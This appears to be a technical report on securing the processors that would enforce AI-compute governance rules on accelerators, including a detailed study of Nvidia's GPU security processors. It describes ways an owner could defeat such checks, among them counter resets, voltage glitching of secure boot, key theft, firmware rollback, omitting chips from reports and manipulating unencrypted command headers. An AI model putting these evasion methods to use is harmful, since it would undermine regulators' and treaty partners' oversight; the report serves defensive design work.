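# The security of the processor that runs governance functions on AI accelerators

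## Why rules enforced on AI chips need a secure processor

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's TPUs. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of these chips at once, and only a few companies design and manufacture them. This has made the chips attractive to people who want verifiable rules on AI development. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. A US executive order of 2023, which the next administration withdrew in January 2025, told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Both relied on figures supplied by developers, and neither included an independent technical way to check them, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI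 Compute* (2026).

Some proposals would build checks into the chip itself. A chip could produce a signed count of the arithmetic it has done or evidence of its location, or it could stop working without a valid licence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found on-chip verification in four of them, usually alongside inspectors, cameras and measurements taken outside the chip. In this report, a governance operation is any such check, measurement, report or restriction made for a regulator, treaty partner, seller or auditor. The governance processor is the programmable processor that carries it out.

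The processor needs to be secure because it runs in the owner's building, on the owner's electricity, and the owner may have a strong interest in making it give a false answer.

### Inside an accelerator server

An accelerator's compute die, a single piece of silicon, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside it in the same package and hold the model's weights and intermediate results. Several accelerators usually share a server with a host CPU, an ordinary server processor that starts jobs and sends the accelerators data over PCIe, a standard link. Accelerators exchange data with their neighbours over faster dedicated links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, and reach other servers through a network interface card. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators monitor temperatures, switch the power on or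 off and install updates without going through the host CPU.

Nearly all these parts contain their own processors, which run firmware, the low-level code that operates a device. Many of them are candidates for running governance functions. Some are on-die processors, small control processors on the same silicon as the accelerator's compute units. The rest are auxiliary processors, located in the accelerator's package, on its board or elsewhere in the server.

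Host CPUs, network cards and switches can observe different parts of a cluster. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a host CPU can access its own server's PCIe and network interfaces but may have no information about the layout of the whole cluster, and network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them.

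### What the processor would have to do

The proposed operations make very different demands on the processor that runs them.

| Operation | Reads | Works out | Stores | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attesting identity and firmware | Fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded | Little; the verifier compares them with an approved list | A private key | The fingerprints, with a fresh challenge from the verifier |
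| Metering computation | Counters of operations, clock cycles or data moved | A running total | The total, through power cuts | The total, the period and the chip's identity |
| Verifying location | A challenge from a server at a known place | Little; the server times the reply | A private key | The reply |
| Checking cluster size | Identities of the chips linked to it | Whether each is authorised and whether the number exceeds a cap | The permitted list or the cap | Its identity to other chips, its list of peers to the verifier |
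| Enforcing licences | The licence and a meter | Whether the licence is genuine, unspent and meant for this chip | The issuer's public key, the chip's identity, the remaining allowance | Nothing necessarily; it slows or stops the chip |
| Classifying workloads | Counters, traffic patterns, perhaps memory contents | What kind of job is running | The classifying program and its records | The result |

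The chip signs with a private key that it keeps, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signatures. An attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the code it is running. Every other report depends on attestation, because a count is only as reliable as the code that produced it. Attestation depends in turn on a root of trust, the component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly because no lower-level component can check it. The root of trust is often a small block of unchangeable start-up code together with a key fixed in the silicon.

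Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly cannot be far away. O'Gara and colleagues observe that an owner who delays replies only makes the estimate less precise, and a regulator can respond by assuming the worst. Copying the private key into a second device is a much more serious attack, because that device can stay in a permitted city and reply in place of a chip that has been moved elsewhere.

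Cluster checks limit the connections between chips, because training a frontier model takes many accelerators joined by fast links. A chip might accept connections only from a fixed group, or only up to an adjustable number. O'Gara and colleagues describe a weakness that the other operations mostly lack. An owner could split one training run across several supposedly separate clusters and use a handful of compromised devices to pass the averaged updates between them. Those few devices could defeat the limit for thousands of chips that nobody has tampered with, whereas a stolen location key frees only one chip.

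Workload classification is the most demanding entry in the table. Ansari reports classifiers that used signals such as power draw and memory traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The users in those tests had no reason to disguise their workloads, and nobody has systematically measured how far the accuracy falls when users disguise them.

### A signing module or a programmable processor

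For several of these operations, the obvious component is a small cryptographic module that holds a key and can only encrypt, decrypt, sign and check signatures. O'Gara and colleagues see real advantages in it. The module is separate from the main processor, even when the two share a die, so flaws in the main processor are less likely to expose the key. It is also small enough that engineers might be able to formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that whole classes of attack cannot work.

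Such a module cannot check whether its input is true, so it will produce a valid signature on a false count. It also cannot classify a workload or implement a rule that its designers did not foresee.

The usual alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that protects running code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A TEE can run arbitrary programs, and it may contain a cryptographic module to protect its keys. An auditor's program could test a model inside the TEE and release only a signed result, without giving the auditor the model or showing the owner the test.

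The main argument for making the processor programmable is that rules change faster than hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls for a compliance processor that uses general-purpose computation, so that decision-makers can change the rules without retooling the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list general-purpose logic and access to workload data first among their design requirements. The pace of the field lends this argument some support. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, so it would grow by a factor of 256 over a four-year hardware cycle.

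That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a fixed circuit can accept a new threshold in a signed message. It cannot adapt to a change in what the rule is about. Ansari describes developers getting around compute thresholds by training a large "teacher" model they never release and using it to produce a smaller one that falls below the threshold. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original. Even an accurate count of total operations will not distinguish these cases from harmless work.

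O'Gara and colleagues worry that a trusted execution environment (TEE) may be more than the job needs. They suggest that a cryptographic module and secure meters, which are counters the user can't alter or reset, might be enough for counting arithmetic. TEEs can slow AI workloads down with extra encryption. They also have a poor security record. Ansari lists Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe among the published attacks on SGX, Intel's TEE for isolating individual programs. Giving a monitoring processor access to more of the accelerator also exposes more to attack and means more confidential material can leak. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether performance counters would be enough to classify workloads or the processor would need to read the accelerator's memory.

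Security engineers would describe the same worry in terms of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and code that must be correct for a security claim to hold. A general-purpose processor with an operating system, drivers and access to model weights makes this base much larger than a signing module and a meter would, and an auditor has to examine every addition.

The simpler design looks better for metering and location, and probably for licences that cap a total. It is not enough once a rule refers to the purpose of a computation, the data used in it or the tests a model has passed. The Center for a New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) divides the work in roughly this way, with a TEE to verify claims about workloads and a dedicated security module to operate licences. Other designs go further in each direction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for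 AI Compute* (2025) proposes a general-purpose processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure, while *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small licence-checking blocks spread across the chip.

With a programmable processor added, the signing module still cannot check what it signs. It now signs whatever the processor sends it, so an attacker will target the processor.

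### One count, from counter to verifier

An example shows how many conditions must be met at once. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the withdrawn US order. Twenty thousand accelerators, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months. Each chip's correct operation count at the end is 5 × 10²¹. Before training starts, every chip has generated its own key pair and the verifier has registered the public key.

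Today's accelerators already count operations, memory accesses and data sent over their links, because engineers use the figures to tune software. The user can control and reset those counters, according to O'Gara and colleagues. An owner who resets them halfway through a computation gets a final reading of half the true amount, so the rest of the system uses a wrong number even if it works correctly. A meter attached only to the floating-point units would also miss any matrix multiplication that the owner had moved to the integer units.

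The counter's reading has to reach the secure processor. If the two share a die, an attacker has to work on the silicon itself to change the signal. If the signal crosses a circuit board, an attacker can access the wires or insert a device that passes on smaller numbers.

The processor has to read the counter regularly, because a 64-bit register that counted single operations would overflow about every ten hours at this speed. Its firmware must also add up the readings and preserve the total when the power goes. Malicious firmware could drop every second reading. The standard defence is secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. It is paired with rollback protection, which refuses firmware older than a version recorded in protected storage. Without rollback protection, an owner could reinstall an old release that is properly signed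 by the manufacturer but has a known vulnerability.

Secure boot is vulnerable to fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for instance through its supply voltage, to cause an error they can use. Petrie and Aarne name a voltage disturbance during the signature check as the most common physical attack on secure boot. On a device without protection against it, the check can pass when it should fail, and the device then runs unauthorised firmware.

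An attacker who obtains the private signing key can sign any total on any computer, without the chip. Keys sometimes leak through side channels, such as the chip's timing, power use or emissions while it is working. Unlike bad firmware, a stolen key can't be fixed with a firmware update, so the verifier has to stop trusting that device's key altogether.

In the last step, the verifier checks each signature against the chip's registered public key and adds up the totals. If the verifier did not send a fresh random challenge, the owner can resubmit an old report. If the register contains a key that never belonged to a real accelerator, any report signed with that key is fabricated. The verifier also needs to know which chips took part. An owner who leaves out 2,000 of the 20,000 chips brings the sum down to 9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, even though every submitted signature is genuine and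 every count is correct. The reporting chips cannot detect this omission, which is why metering proposals repeatedly include cluster checks and chip registries.

### The owner as attacker

Most chip security protects a device's user from other people. When a chip enforces governance rules, the user is the possible attacker. Some console makers and payment-card issuers face a similar problem, but commercial AI hardware developed around the needs of cloud customers, who share machines and want to keep their data from each other and from the cloud provider. CNAS warns that commercial versions of the features it relies on generally lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

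That attacker also has time. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that an accelerator's working life is around three years, during which the owner can study spare units, break some and try again. The tools are getting cheaper too, including electron microscopes that image a chip's structure and focused ion beams that can alter its circuits.

How much an attacker fears being caught matters a great deal. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A company in the minimal setting will spend little and strongly wants to avoid being caught. A covert attacker, such as a government cheating on a treaty, will spend heavily but must stay hidden. An open attacker does not care about being caught. Ansari classifies attackers by capability. Commercial firms will mostly look for weak firmware checks and flaws in licence logic. Well-funded non-state groups can buy the equipment for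 side-channel and voltage attacks. States have semiconductor laboratories that can probe and rewire individual chips. The two scales are independent, so a state can move from covert to open as soon as it leaves an agreement, with no change in its capabilities.

Attacks also differ in how easily they scale. A remote attack works through software or a network connection, so once someone has found a flaw, they can exploit it on thousands of chips with little extra effort. A physical attack requires physical access to each device. Ansari argues that the most sophisticated physical attacks do not scale, since editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. Ansari sees a more serious danger from states in supply-chain compromise, where a backdoor inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging is copied into an entire production run.

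This holds for laboratory work on single chips but may not hold more widely. If many devices share a secret, extracting it from one compromises all the others. Cluster limits may fail after only a few chips have been compromised. Factory-scale rework of hardware is also plausible, since O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines rebuilding consumer graphics cards for data-centre AI. A designer would therefore want separate keys for every chip and to know, for each operation, how many compromised chips it takes to break the rule.

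How much physical protection is enough depends on whether the operation concerns the past or the future. The vocabulary here is loose in everyday use, so it helps to fix it:

- **Tamper-resistant** hardware raises the cost of interference beyond the budget of some attackers.
- **Tamper-proof** hardware puts it beyond every relevant attacker, which is a goal more than a description of any existing product.
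- **Tamper-evident** hardware shows an inspector that someone has physically interfered with it.
- **Tamper-responsive** hardware reacts to interference it detects, for instance by erasing its keys or disabling itself.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past use, provided that nobody can interfere with a large number of devices undetected. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows to distrust that chip's reports. Enforcing a promise about future use is harder, because a broken seal won't deter an owner who has decided to break the promise openly. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker gets past the checks. The flexHEG memo is stricter and requires that no technically viable bypass leave the chip usable.

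Ansari thinks that is the wrong standard and would settle for tamper evidence, like that used in nuclear inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten give perhaps the best reason to agree, at least in part. In the regime they describe, every chip sits in a monitored facility, and someone can shut off the building's power if all else fails. Where a treaty body can really do that, it is less important that the chip be able to destroy itself. But no treaty body can cut the power to chips that have been smuggled, or to a facility whose government has expelled the inspectors.

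The engineering for either standard is unfinished. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. They also point out that a sealed enclosure for an accelerator must let out a great deal of heat and let very fast data links through, and each requires an opening or a bridge in the barrier.

### Where to put the processor

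Every design has to put the governance processor somewhere, and four considerations decide how good the place is.

A governance processor first needs access to the data it is meant to check. A processor on the accelerator's die can be wired directly to the counters, while one on the network card handles traffic between servers but cannot directly observe work that stays inside a single accelerator. Features with a legitimate purpose can also block access. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia lets outside devices read an accelerator's memory directly, but that its confidential-computing mode, which protects customers' data, prevents this.

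Isolation is the separation between the governance processor and everything the owner controls. Putting the processor on the same die as the accelerator protects its signals from physical tampering, but can expose it to flaws in other components if they share memory or caches. A separate chip has a clearer boundary, but an attacker may find it easier to detach it or feed it false readings.

Auditability means that outside parties, such as treaty partners, can confirm what the processor does. A treaty partner will want to rule out both a surveillance backdoor and a hidden exemption for the other side. This is hard with firmware on a proprietary accelerator and easier with a small, dedicated hardware block whose design is open to inspection.

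The options also differ in how long they take to deploy. Software on the host CPU is the quickest, followed closely by firmware updates to existing components, though these updates usually need the chip maker's signature. New silicon takes years. Drawing on figures from the research institute Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new generation of accelerators takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old one in frontier work, and that getting a change into all the leading designs adds one to four years. On those numbers, if manufacturers started in late 2026, most frontier computation would be running on chips with the new processor by some point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Any faster option has to use processors that are already in the servers or can be added to them.

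## Nvidia's security and control processors on the GPU

Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs contain programmable processors that start up securely, hold a unique device key and control the rest of the chip. Nvidia built these processors to run its GPUs and to protect customers' data in other companies' data centres. After a firmware update, the processors could also run a governance operation without new silicon. They are on the same die as the counters that the operation would have to read.

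According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), each Nvidia chipset typically includes 10 to 40 processor cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use in its own designs. Nvidia began switching to RISC-V in 2016 because its older Falcon microcontrollers could not do 64-bit work, and in 2024 it passed one billion RISC-V cores shipped. Most of the cores handle video decoding, displays, power management and similar jobs. Three of the processors are central to security on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and on its successor, Blackwell.

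The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the GPU's internal root of trust. It starts running read-only code inside the chip as soon as the power comes on, and it must establish the chain of trust before any other firmware may run.

The GPU System Processor (GSP) controls the GPU. The driver, the host software that operates the device, used to write directly to the GPU's control registers, small storage locations whose values determine what the hardware does. Now the driver sends higher-level commands to the GSP, which writes to the registers. RISC-V International describes the GSP as having full access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers.

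SEC2, also called the Secure Processor, handles protected data and commands as they enter the GPU. It can decrypt data and verify signatures, but it cannot encrypt. It also wipes sensitive data from the GPU's memory.

Much of what is publicly known about how these processors fit together comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University for the MLSys conference. The paper examines confidential computing, which Nvidia first offered on Hopper GPUs. A cloud customer runs a confidential virtual machine (VM) on the host CPU, which encrypts the VM's memory so that the cloud operator can't read it. Nvidia's confidential mode extends this protected area to the GPU.

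### From power-on to working firmware

On Ampere GPUs, the generation before Hopper, SEC2 starts by running its boot ROM, code that nobody can change after manufacture. The boot ROM verifies a program called the Booter, which runs on SEC2 in a privileged mode called heavy-secure. The Booter then loads the Resource Manager, the GSP's main firmware.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* page describes another heavy-secure program, FWSEC, stored in the graphics board's start-up firmware (VBIOS). After a reset, FWSEC verifies the firmware of other microcontrollers, such as the one that manages power, before loading it. When the driver requests it, FWSEC also sets aside a write-protected region of memory that only heavy-secure code can then use. FWSEC comes with RSA signatures that use 3,072-bit keys.

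In this sequence, the driver must extract code from the VBIOS, manage both SEC2 and the GSP, and get the Booter to load the Resource Manager. Because of the signatures, the GPU's security doesn't depend on trusting the driver, but every handover is another place where the design could contain a mistake.

Hopper and Blackwell replace most of this with a single exchange of messages. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page sets out the steps:

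1. The FSP boots from its own ROM. The driver keeps reading a status register until the FSP has finished.
2. The driver sends the FSP a Chain of Trust message, which gives the location in host memory of the next piece of firmware, the FMC. The message also contains a SHA-384 hash (a 384-bit fingerprint of the firmware), an RSA-3K public key, an RSA-3K signature and the location of the GSP's start-up settings.
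3. The FSP checks the FMC's signature and starts it.
4. The FMC authenticates the Resource Manager and launches it on the GSP.
5. The FSP returns a success or error message to the driver.

The messages use MCTP, a standard format for management traffic between components, with an Nvidia header that identifies the message type (0x14 for Chain of Trust, 0x15 for the FSP's response).

The driver, which the owner controls, sends the public key in the same message as the firmware location. A signature check against that key protects the GPU only if the FSP can also distinguish Nvidia's key from one that an attacker generated. The usual solution is to store a fingerprint of the right key in the chip. The kernel documentation does not describe this step, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the company (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that the GPU runs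 only firmware with Nvidia's signature and that the hardware prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

Nvidia usually bundles the GSP's firmware with its driver releases, as Gu and colleagues point out. An ordinary driver update could therefore deliver a governance function. But the owner decides which release to install, so the function would depend on rollback protection. The white paper lists software rollback among the attacks that confidential computing defends against, but it doesn't describe the mechanism.

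Some boards have another root of trust outside the GPU, Microchip's CEC1736 controller. A 2024 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, includes a reply that Gu and colleagues attribute to an Nvidia engineer. According to this reply, the external controller owns the board's flash memory and authenticates the FSP's firmware, and the FSP's boot ROM then authenticates the same firmware again. An attacker would have to get past both checks to load altered FSP firmware. The external controller can also attest to its own state and the flash contents without going through the host.

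According to the same reply, SEC2 comes last in the chain, after the external controller, the FSP and the GSP. The order is less clear on Blackwell. The kernel documentation says that SEC2 is not involved in starting the GSP on either generation, but Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver suggesting that Blackwell can also start the GSP through SEC2.

The FSP also accepts messages that read or change the GPU's configuration without a firmware update. The kernel documentation calls these settings "knobs" and gives confidential computing mode and NVLink configuration as examples. Each knob has a value for the current session and a stored value for later boots. A governance limit on connections between chips could plausibly use the same system if the FSP accepted changes only from someone other than the owner.

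### Device keys and attestation

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on each GPU and issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. The GPU signs its attestation reports with a different key, the Attestation Key, which it derives at start-up from a fused secret and measurements of some of its firmware. Changing that firmware changes the Attestation Key. The GPU uses its Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the Attestation Key, which links each report to a particular GPU.

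In confidential computing, the verifier is a program in the customer's virtual machine. It checks a chain of five certificates ending with Nvidia's root certificate. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Then it requests the report and compares its 64 records, which contain hashes of firmware and configuration, with reference values from another Nvidia service. A developer's outline of the process in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* begins with a nonce, a fresh random challenge from the verifier.

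A regulator could use most of this unchanged to find out which firmware a GPU is running. But it would rely on Nvidia at each step, because Nvidia certifies the devices, maintains the revocation list and publishes the hashes that count as correct. In its guidance for network devices, NVIDIA (2026) similarly states that the certificates in its external roots of trust lead back to an Nvidia root and that it does not support alternatives.

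Sources disagree about which processor performs attestation. Gu and colleagues report that a 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's conference, assigned the job to the FSP, whereas the company's patents assign it to SEC2. The reply in the forum thread instead places it on the GSP, where one software partition handles attestation messages and another signs them. Gu and colleagues favour SEC2 in both the paper and their MLSys slides, and they describe the device key as accessible to SEC2 alone. Yet their account of the certificates ties the device's identity to the GSP's boot ROM. They suggest that Nvidia has moved functions between processors from one generation to the next.

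They also argue that the answer makes no difference to security, because both the FSP and SEC2 lie within the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who has to trust the whole GPU anyway, but the answer matters more to a governance designer. The GSP constantly receives commands from the owner's driver, so a flaw in its firmware might give an attacker access to a signing key on the GSP. A key that only SEC2 can reach would be safer. An auditor would need a definite answer from Nvidia before deciding how much code to examine.

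### Session keys

The GPU and CPU also negotiate keys to encrypt the traffic between them. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GSP carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a connection that others can read. They use SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. From the shared secret they derive 44 keys. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 are for the copy engines, which move bulk data. Each of the eight logical engines has four keys, one for each direction of transfer at each of two levels of software privilege.

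The virtual machine and the GPU exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts it after taking it out. Each side also keeps a counter that changes the encryption of every message, so the receiver rejects an old message if an attacker sends it again. The keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

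This encryption protects a customer from the company that runs the server. It is much less useful in a governance check on the server's owner, who can also run the virtual machine. The driver in the virtual machine holds the session keys, so whoever runs the virtual machine can read everything sent over the encrypted link. A governance operation on the GPU would have to rely on signed firmware and attestation instead, unless a regulator or auditor controlled the virtual machine.

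The protection also covers few GPUs by the standards of AI training. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Hopper mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine but leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic, again for up to eight GPUs. Applying a rule to a cluster of thousands of chips would require a way to link the attestations of many separate servers.

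### What the host can still see and change

Gu and colleagues tested how well the confidential mode resists an attacker who controls the host. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, but the software at the time let them assign only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. They modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to record what passed between the driver and the GPU. For closed software, they substituted their own version of a cryptographic library and observed which keys it used. They compared the results with Nvidia's patents. The GPU's own firmware is closed, so they inferred much of what happens inside the chip from the traffic entering and leaving it.

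In one experiment, the researchers measured the firewall around the control registers. In normal operation, the host reaches these registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. The researchers read the whole window four bytes at a time, first in normal mode and then in confidential mode, which took about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
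|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of locations that returned a non-zero value fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. The remaining 1,042 are hard to judge because Nvidia does not publish what most of its registers do, and some may report only temperature or general health. The scan also measures exposure only partly. It tested reading but not writing, and a zero can mean that a register is hidden, that no register exists at that address, or that the register contains zero. Gu and colleagues ask Nvidia to explain what the exposed registers are for and why the host needs them.

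The figures for normal mode matter as much for governance. Gu and colleagues write that outside confidential mode, host administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. They could therefore easily falsify the readings of a meter that depended on one of those registers. To prevent this, the verifier would have to require confidential mode, or Nvidia would have to build a similar firewall that the owner could not turn off.

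The researchers also identified six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and looked for gaps in each.

| Data path | Protection in confidential mode | What an attacker on the host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Read the queue information and change the markers that show which command comes next |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted data | Estimate the size of larger transfers from their timing |
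| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted reports | See when the GPU logs a new fault |
| Unified memory, which moves data automatically between CPU and GPU | Encrypted work queues, or queues inside protected GPU memory | Read and change SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Signed commands | Read the commands and change the completion signals |
| CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programs | Unknown | Unknown |

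The gap in the GSP's command path looks the most serious. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command and found that the driver encrypts their contents but leaves the headers around them in plain text. An attacker can follow the GSP's activity from these headers. By changing the position markers, the attacker may also be able to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers as well.

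With unified memory, an attacker could try to point SEC2 at a false list of commands, but SEC2 checks the signature on each command and should reject forgeries. The completion signals that tell the driver a block of memory has been wiped have no such protection, because SEC2 cannot encrypt and Gu and colleagues found no key for protecting messages from SEC2 back to the driver. An attacker could therefore interfere with these signals.

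The timing leak is narrower, letting the host tell large transfers from small ones without seeing their contents. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

CUDA traffic would be the most valuable to understand because it includes the model weights, the training data and the programs that process them. The researchers saw the CUDA driver collect keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which suggests that it encrypts this traffic. They could not confirm how because the software is closed-source.

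None of these experiments extracted a device key, forged an attestation report or ran unsigned firmware. The attacks require control of the host software, which every owner has, but no laboratory equipment. A weakness in the queue does little to help an owner defeat a meter that runs entirely in GPU firmware, because the owner can already withhold commands from the GSP. It matters more for governance if an auditor tests a model inside a confidential virtual machine on the owner's server, because the owner could then disrupt the auditor's commands from outside the virtual machine.

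Gu and colleagues disclosed all their security findings to Nvidia's product security team. Their paper does not report a fix for the exposed headers. Newer drivers have two separate keys for memory wiping but use only the signature key. The researchers suspect that Nvidia may eventually use the other key to encrypt the wiping commands. Encrypting the PCIe link would remove the need for the staging buffer, but both the CPU and the GPU would have to support it. Linux gained initial support for this encryption in February 2026, according to the paper, although the release notes for version 590 of Nvidia's driver still listed only the staging-buffer method for Hopper and Blackwell.

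### Hardening the processors

*How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025), a talk at the DEF CON security conference in August 2025, describes the combination of software and hardware defences that Nvidia uses to protect its RISC-V processors. Zabrocki, Nvidia's director of offensive security, gave the talk with his colleague Marko Mitic.

The main software defence is a separation kernel, a very small program that divides a processor into partitions and keeps them from interfering with each other. RISC-V International compares it to a basic hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. On the GSP, the kernel separates the firmware that serves different virtual machines. Engineers can verify each partition on its own. A governance operation could run in its own partition, so that a bug in the code for managing graphics memory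 would not automatically expose the meter.

Pointer masking makes the processor core ignore some of the upper bits of a memory address, so software can store a tag there. Testing tools can use these tags to catch a program that accesses memory it should not. I/O memory protection (IOPMP) covers memory accesses that do not come from the core's own instructions. Other hardware on a chip can often read and write memory directly, and without this check it could bypass the boundaries that the separation kernel sets.

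It is less certain which of the other defences Nvidia has already shipped. Control-flow integrity restricts where the processor can jump in a program, so that an attacker who corrupts memory can't easily combine existing pieces of code into a new program. Memory tagging makes the hardware compare a tag in the pointer with one attached to the memory. The abstract of Zabrocki's talk lists both under future work. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), an AI-written summary of the same speakers' Black Hat version of the talk, lists them as defences that Nvidia has built. It also mentions hardware protection against glitches, the voltage disturbances and similar faults that can make a signature check pass when it should fail. The abstract is the better evidence for the state of control-flow integrity and memory tagging. The summary is the only source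 for the glitch protection, and it gives no design details or test results.

Nvidia wrote parts of its security firmware in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that allows mathematical proofs about a program. The fullest account is *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. In late 2018, a small Nvidia team spent three months converting nearly all of two programs from C to SPARK. One of the programs served as a root of trust for code on several other security processors. By the second quarter of 2022, more than fifty Nvidia developers had SPARK training, and Nvidia was using the language in GPU firmware, parts of its boot ROMs and components of an isolation kernel.

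The proofs come at two levels. At the basic level, the tools prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer or calculating a number too large to store. In the case study, a manager at Nvidia estimates that about 70% of common published vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK. At the more demanding level, engineers specify what a program should do and prove that the code does it. According to AdaCore, Nvidia does this only in some cases, for selected properties.

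Conference Intel's description of "a formally verified separation kernel" is easy to misread. AdaCore says, more modestly, that Nvidia verified components of an isolation kernel. Even a complete proof would cover only the properties the engineers specified. Suppose they prove that a boot program accepts firmware only if it has a valid signature. If they forgot to require a minimum version number, the proof still holds and the program will accept an old signed release with a known flaw.

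A proof about code also assumes that the processor executes the code correctly, which a voltage glitch prevents. The proofs that AdaCore describes do not cover leaks through timing or power use, or any C code in the same system. Nvidia chose to convert small, critical programs and left other components in C.

### Flaws in GPU firmware

Nvidia's recent security bulletins give some idea of the flaws that remain. In March 2025 the company disclosed a flaw in the VBIOS of its eight-GPU Hopper servers. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025), a customer with ordinary access to a GPU could write to an unsupported location and put the device into a bad state. Nvidia said the flaw could cause denial of service, and its severity score is 6.8 out of 10.

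In September 2025 Nvidia disclosed a VBIOS misconfiguration that let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), from the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 4.2 and again lists denial of service as the possible harm. The flaw affected both current GPU generations. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* lists Hopper server firmware up to version 1.7.1 and Blackwell firmware up to 1.2.0. The attacker needed local access and some privileges on the machine. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, records the same kind of debug flaw in a switch chip that connects the GPUs in a server, which Nvidia calls LS10 internally.

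All three flaws have modest scores, and none of the entries reports stolen keys or unsigned firmware. But the scores reflect the risk to ordinary users, not how useful a flaw would be to an owner trying to defeat a governance check. Debug functions let engineers inspect and control a device, so an unsafe debug setting might help such an owner more than its score of 4.2 suggests, although the public entries are too brief to show whether this one would have. It was also a configuration error, which a proof that code contains no run-time errors does not rule out.

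A larger bulletin in May 2026 concerned the host's drivers, not the GPU's firmware. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14 flaws, the worst of which had a severity score of 8.8 and could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. The flaws are less alarming for governance than they sound, because the owner already controls the driver and a sound design has to assume that it is hostile.

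### Running governance functions on these processors

No processor elsewhere in the server has access to the accelerator comparable to the GSP's. A meter on the GSP could read signals that never leave the die, so the owner could not falsify them by tampering with the circuit board. The GSP also manages the GPU's resources, so it could plausibly slow or stop work when a licence runs out. Hopper and Blackwell have the fused key, secure boot and attestation that the meter would need.

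The GSP has wide access, but its main firmware has to process well over a thousand types of command from the owner's driver, and each is a possible route for an attack. The FSP and SEC2 have narrower jobs, but the public descriptions cover start-up, configuration, data protection and memory wiping, and do not show that either could monitor a workload continuously. The most natural design would do the counting in a separate GSP partition and sign the total with a key that the rest of the GSP's firmware cannot reach. Only Nvidia can say whether the current hardware allows this.

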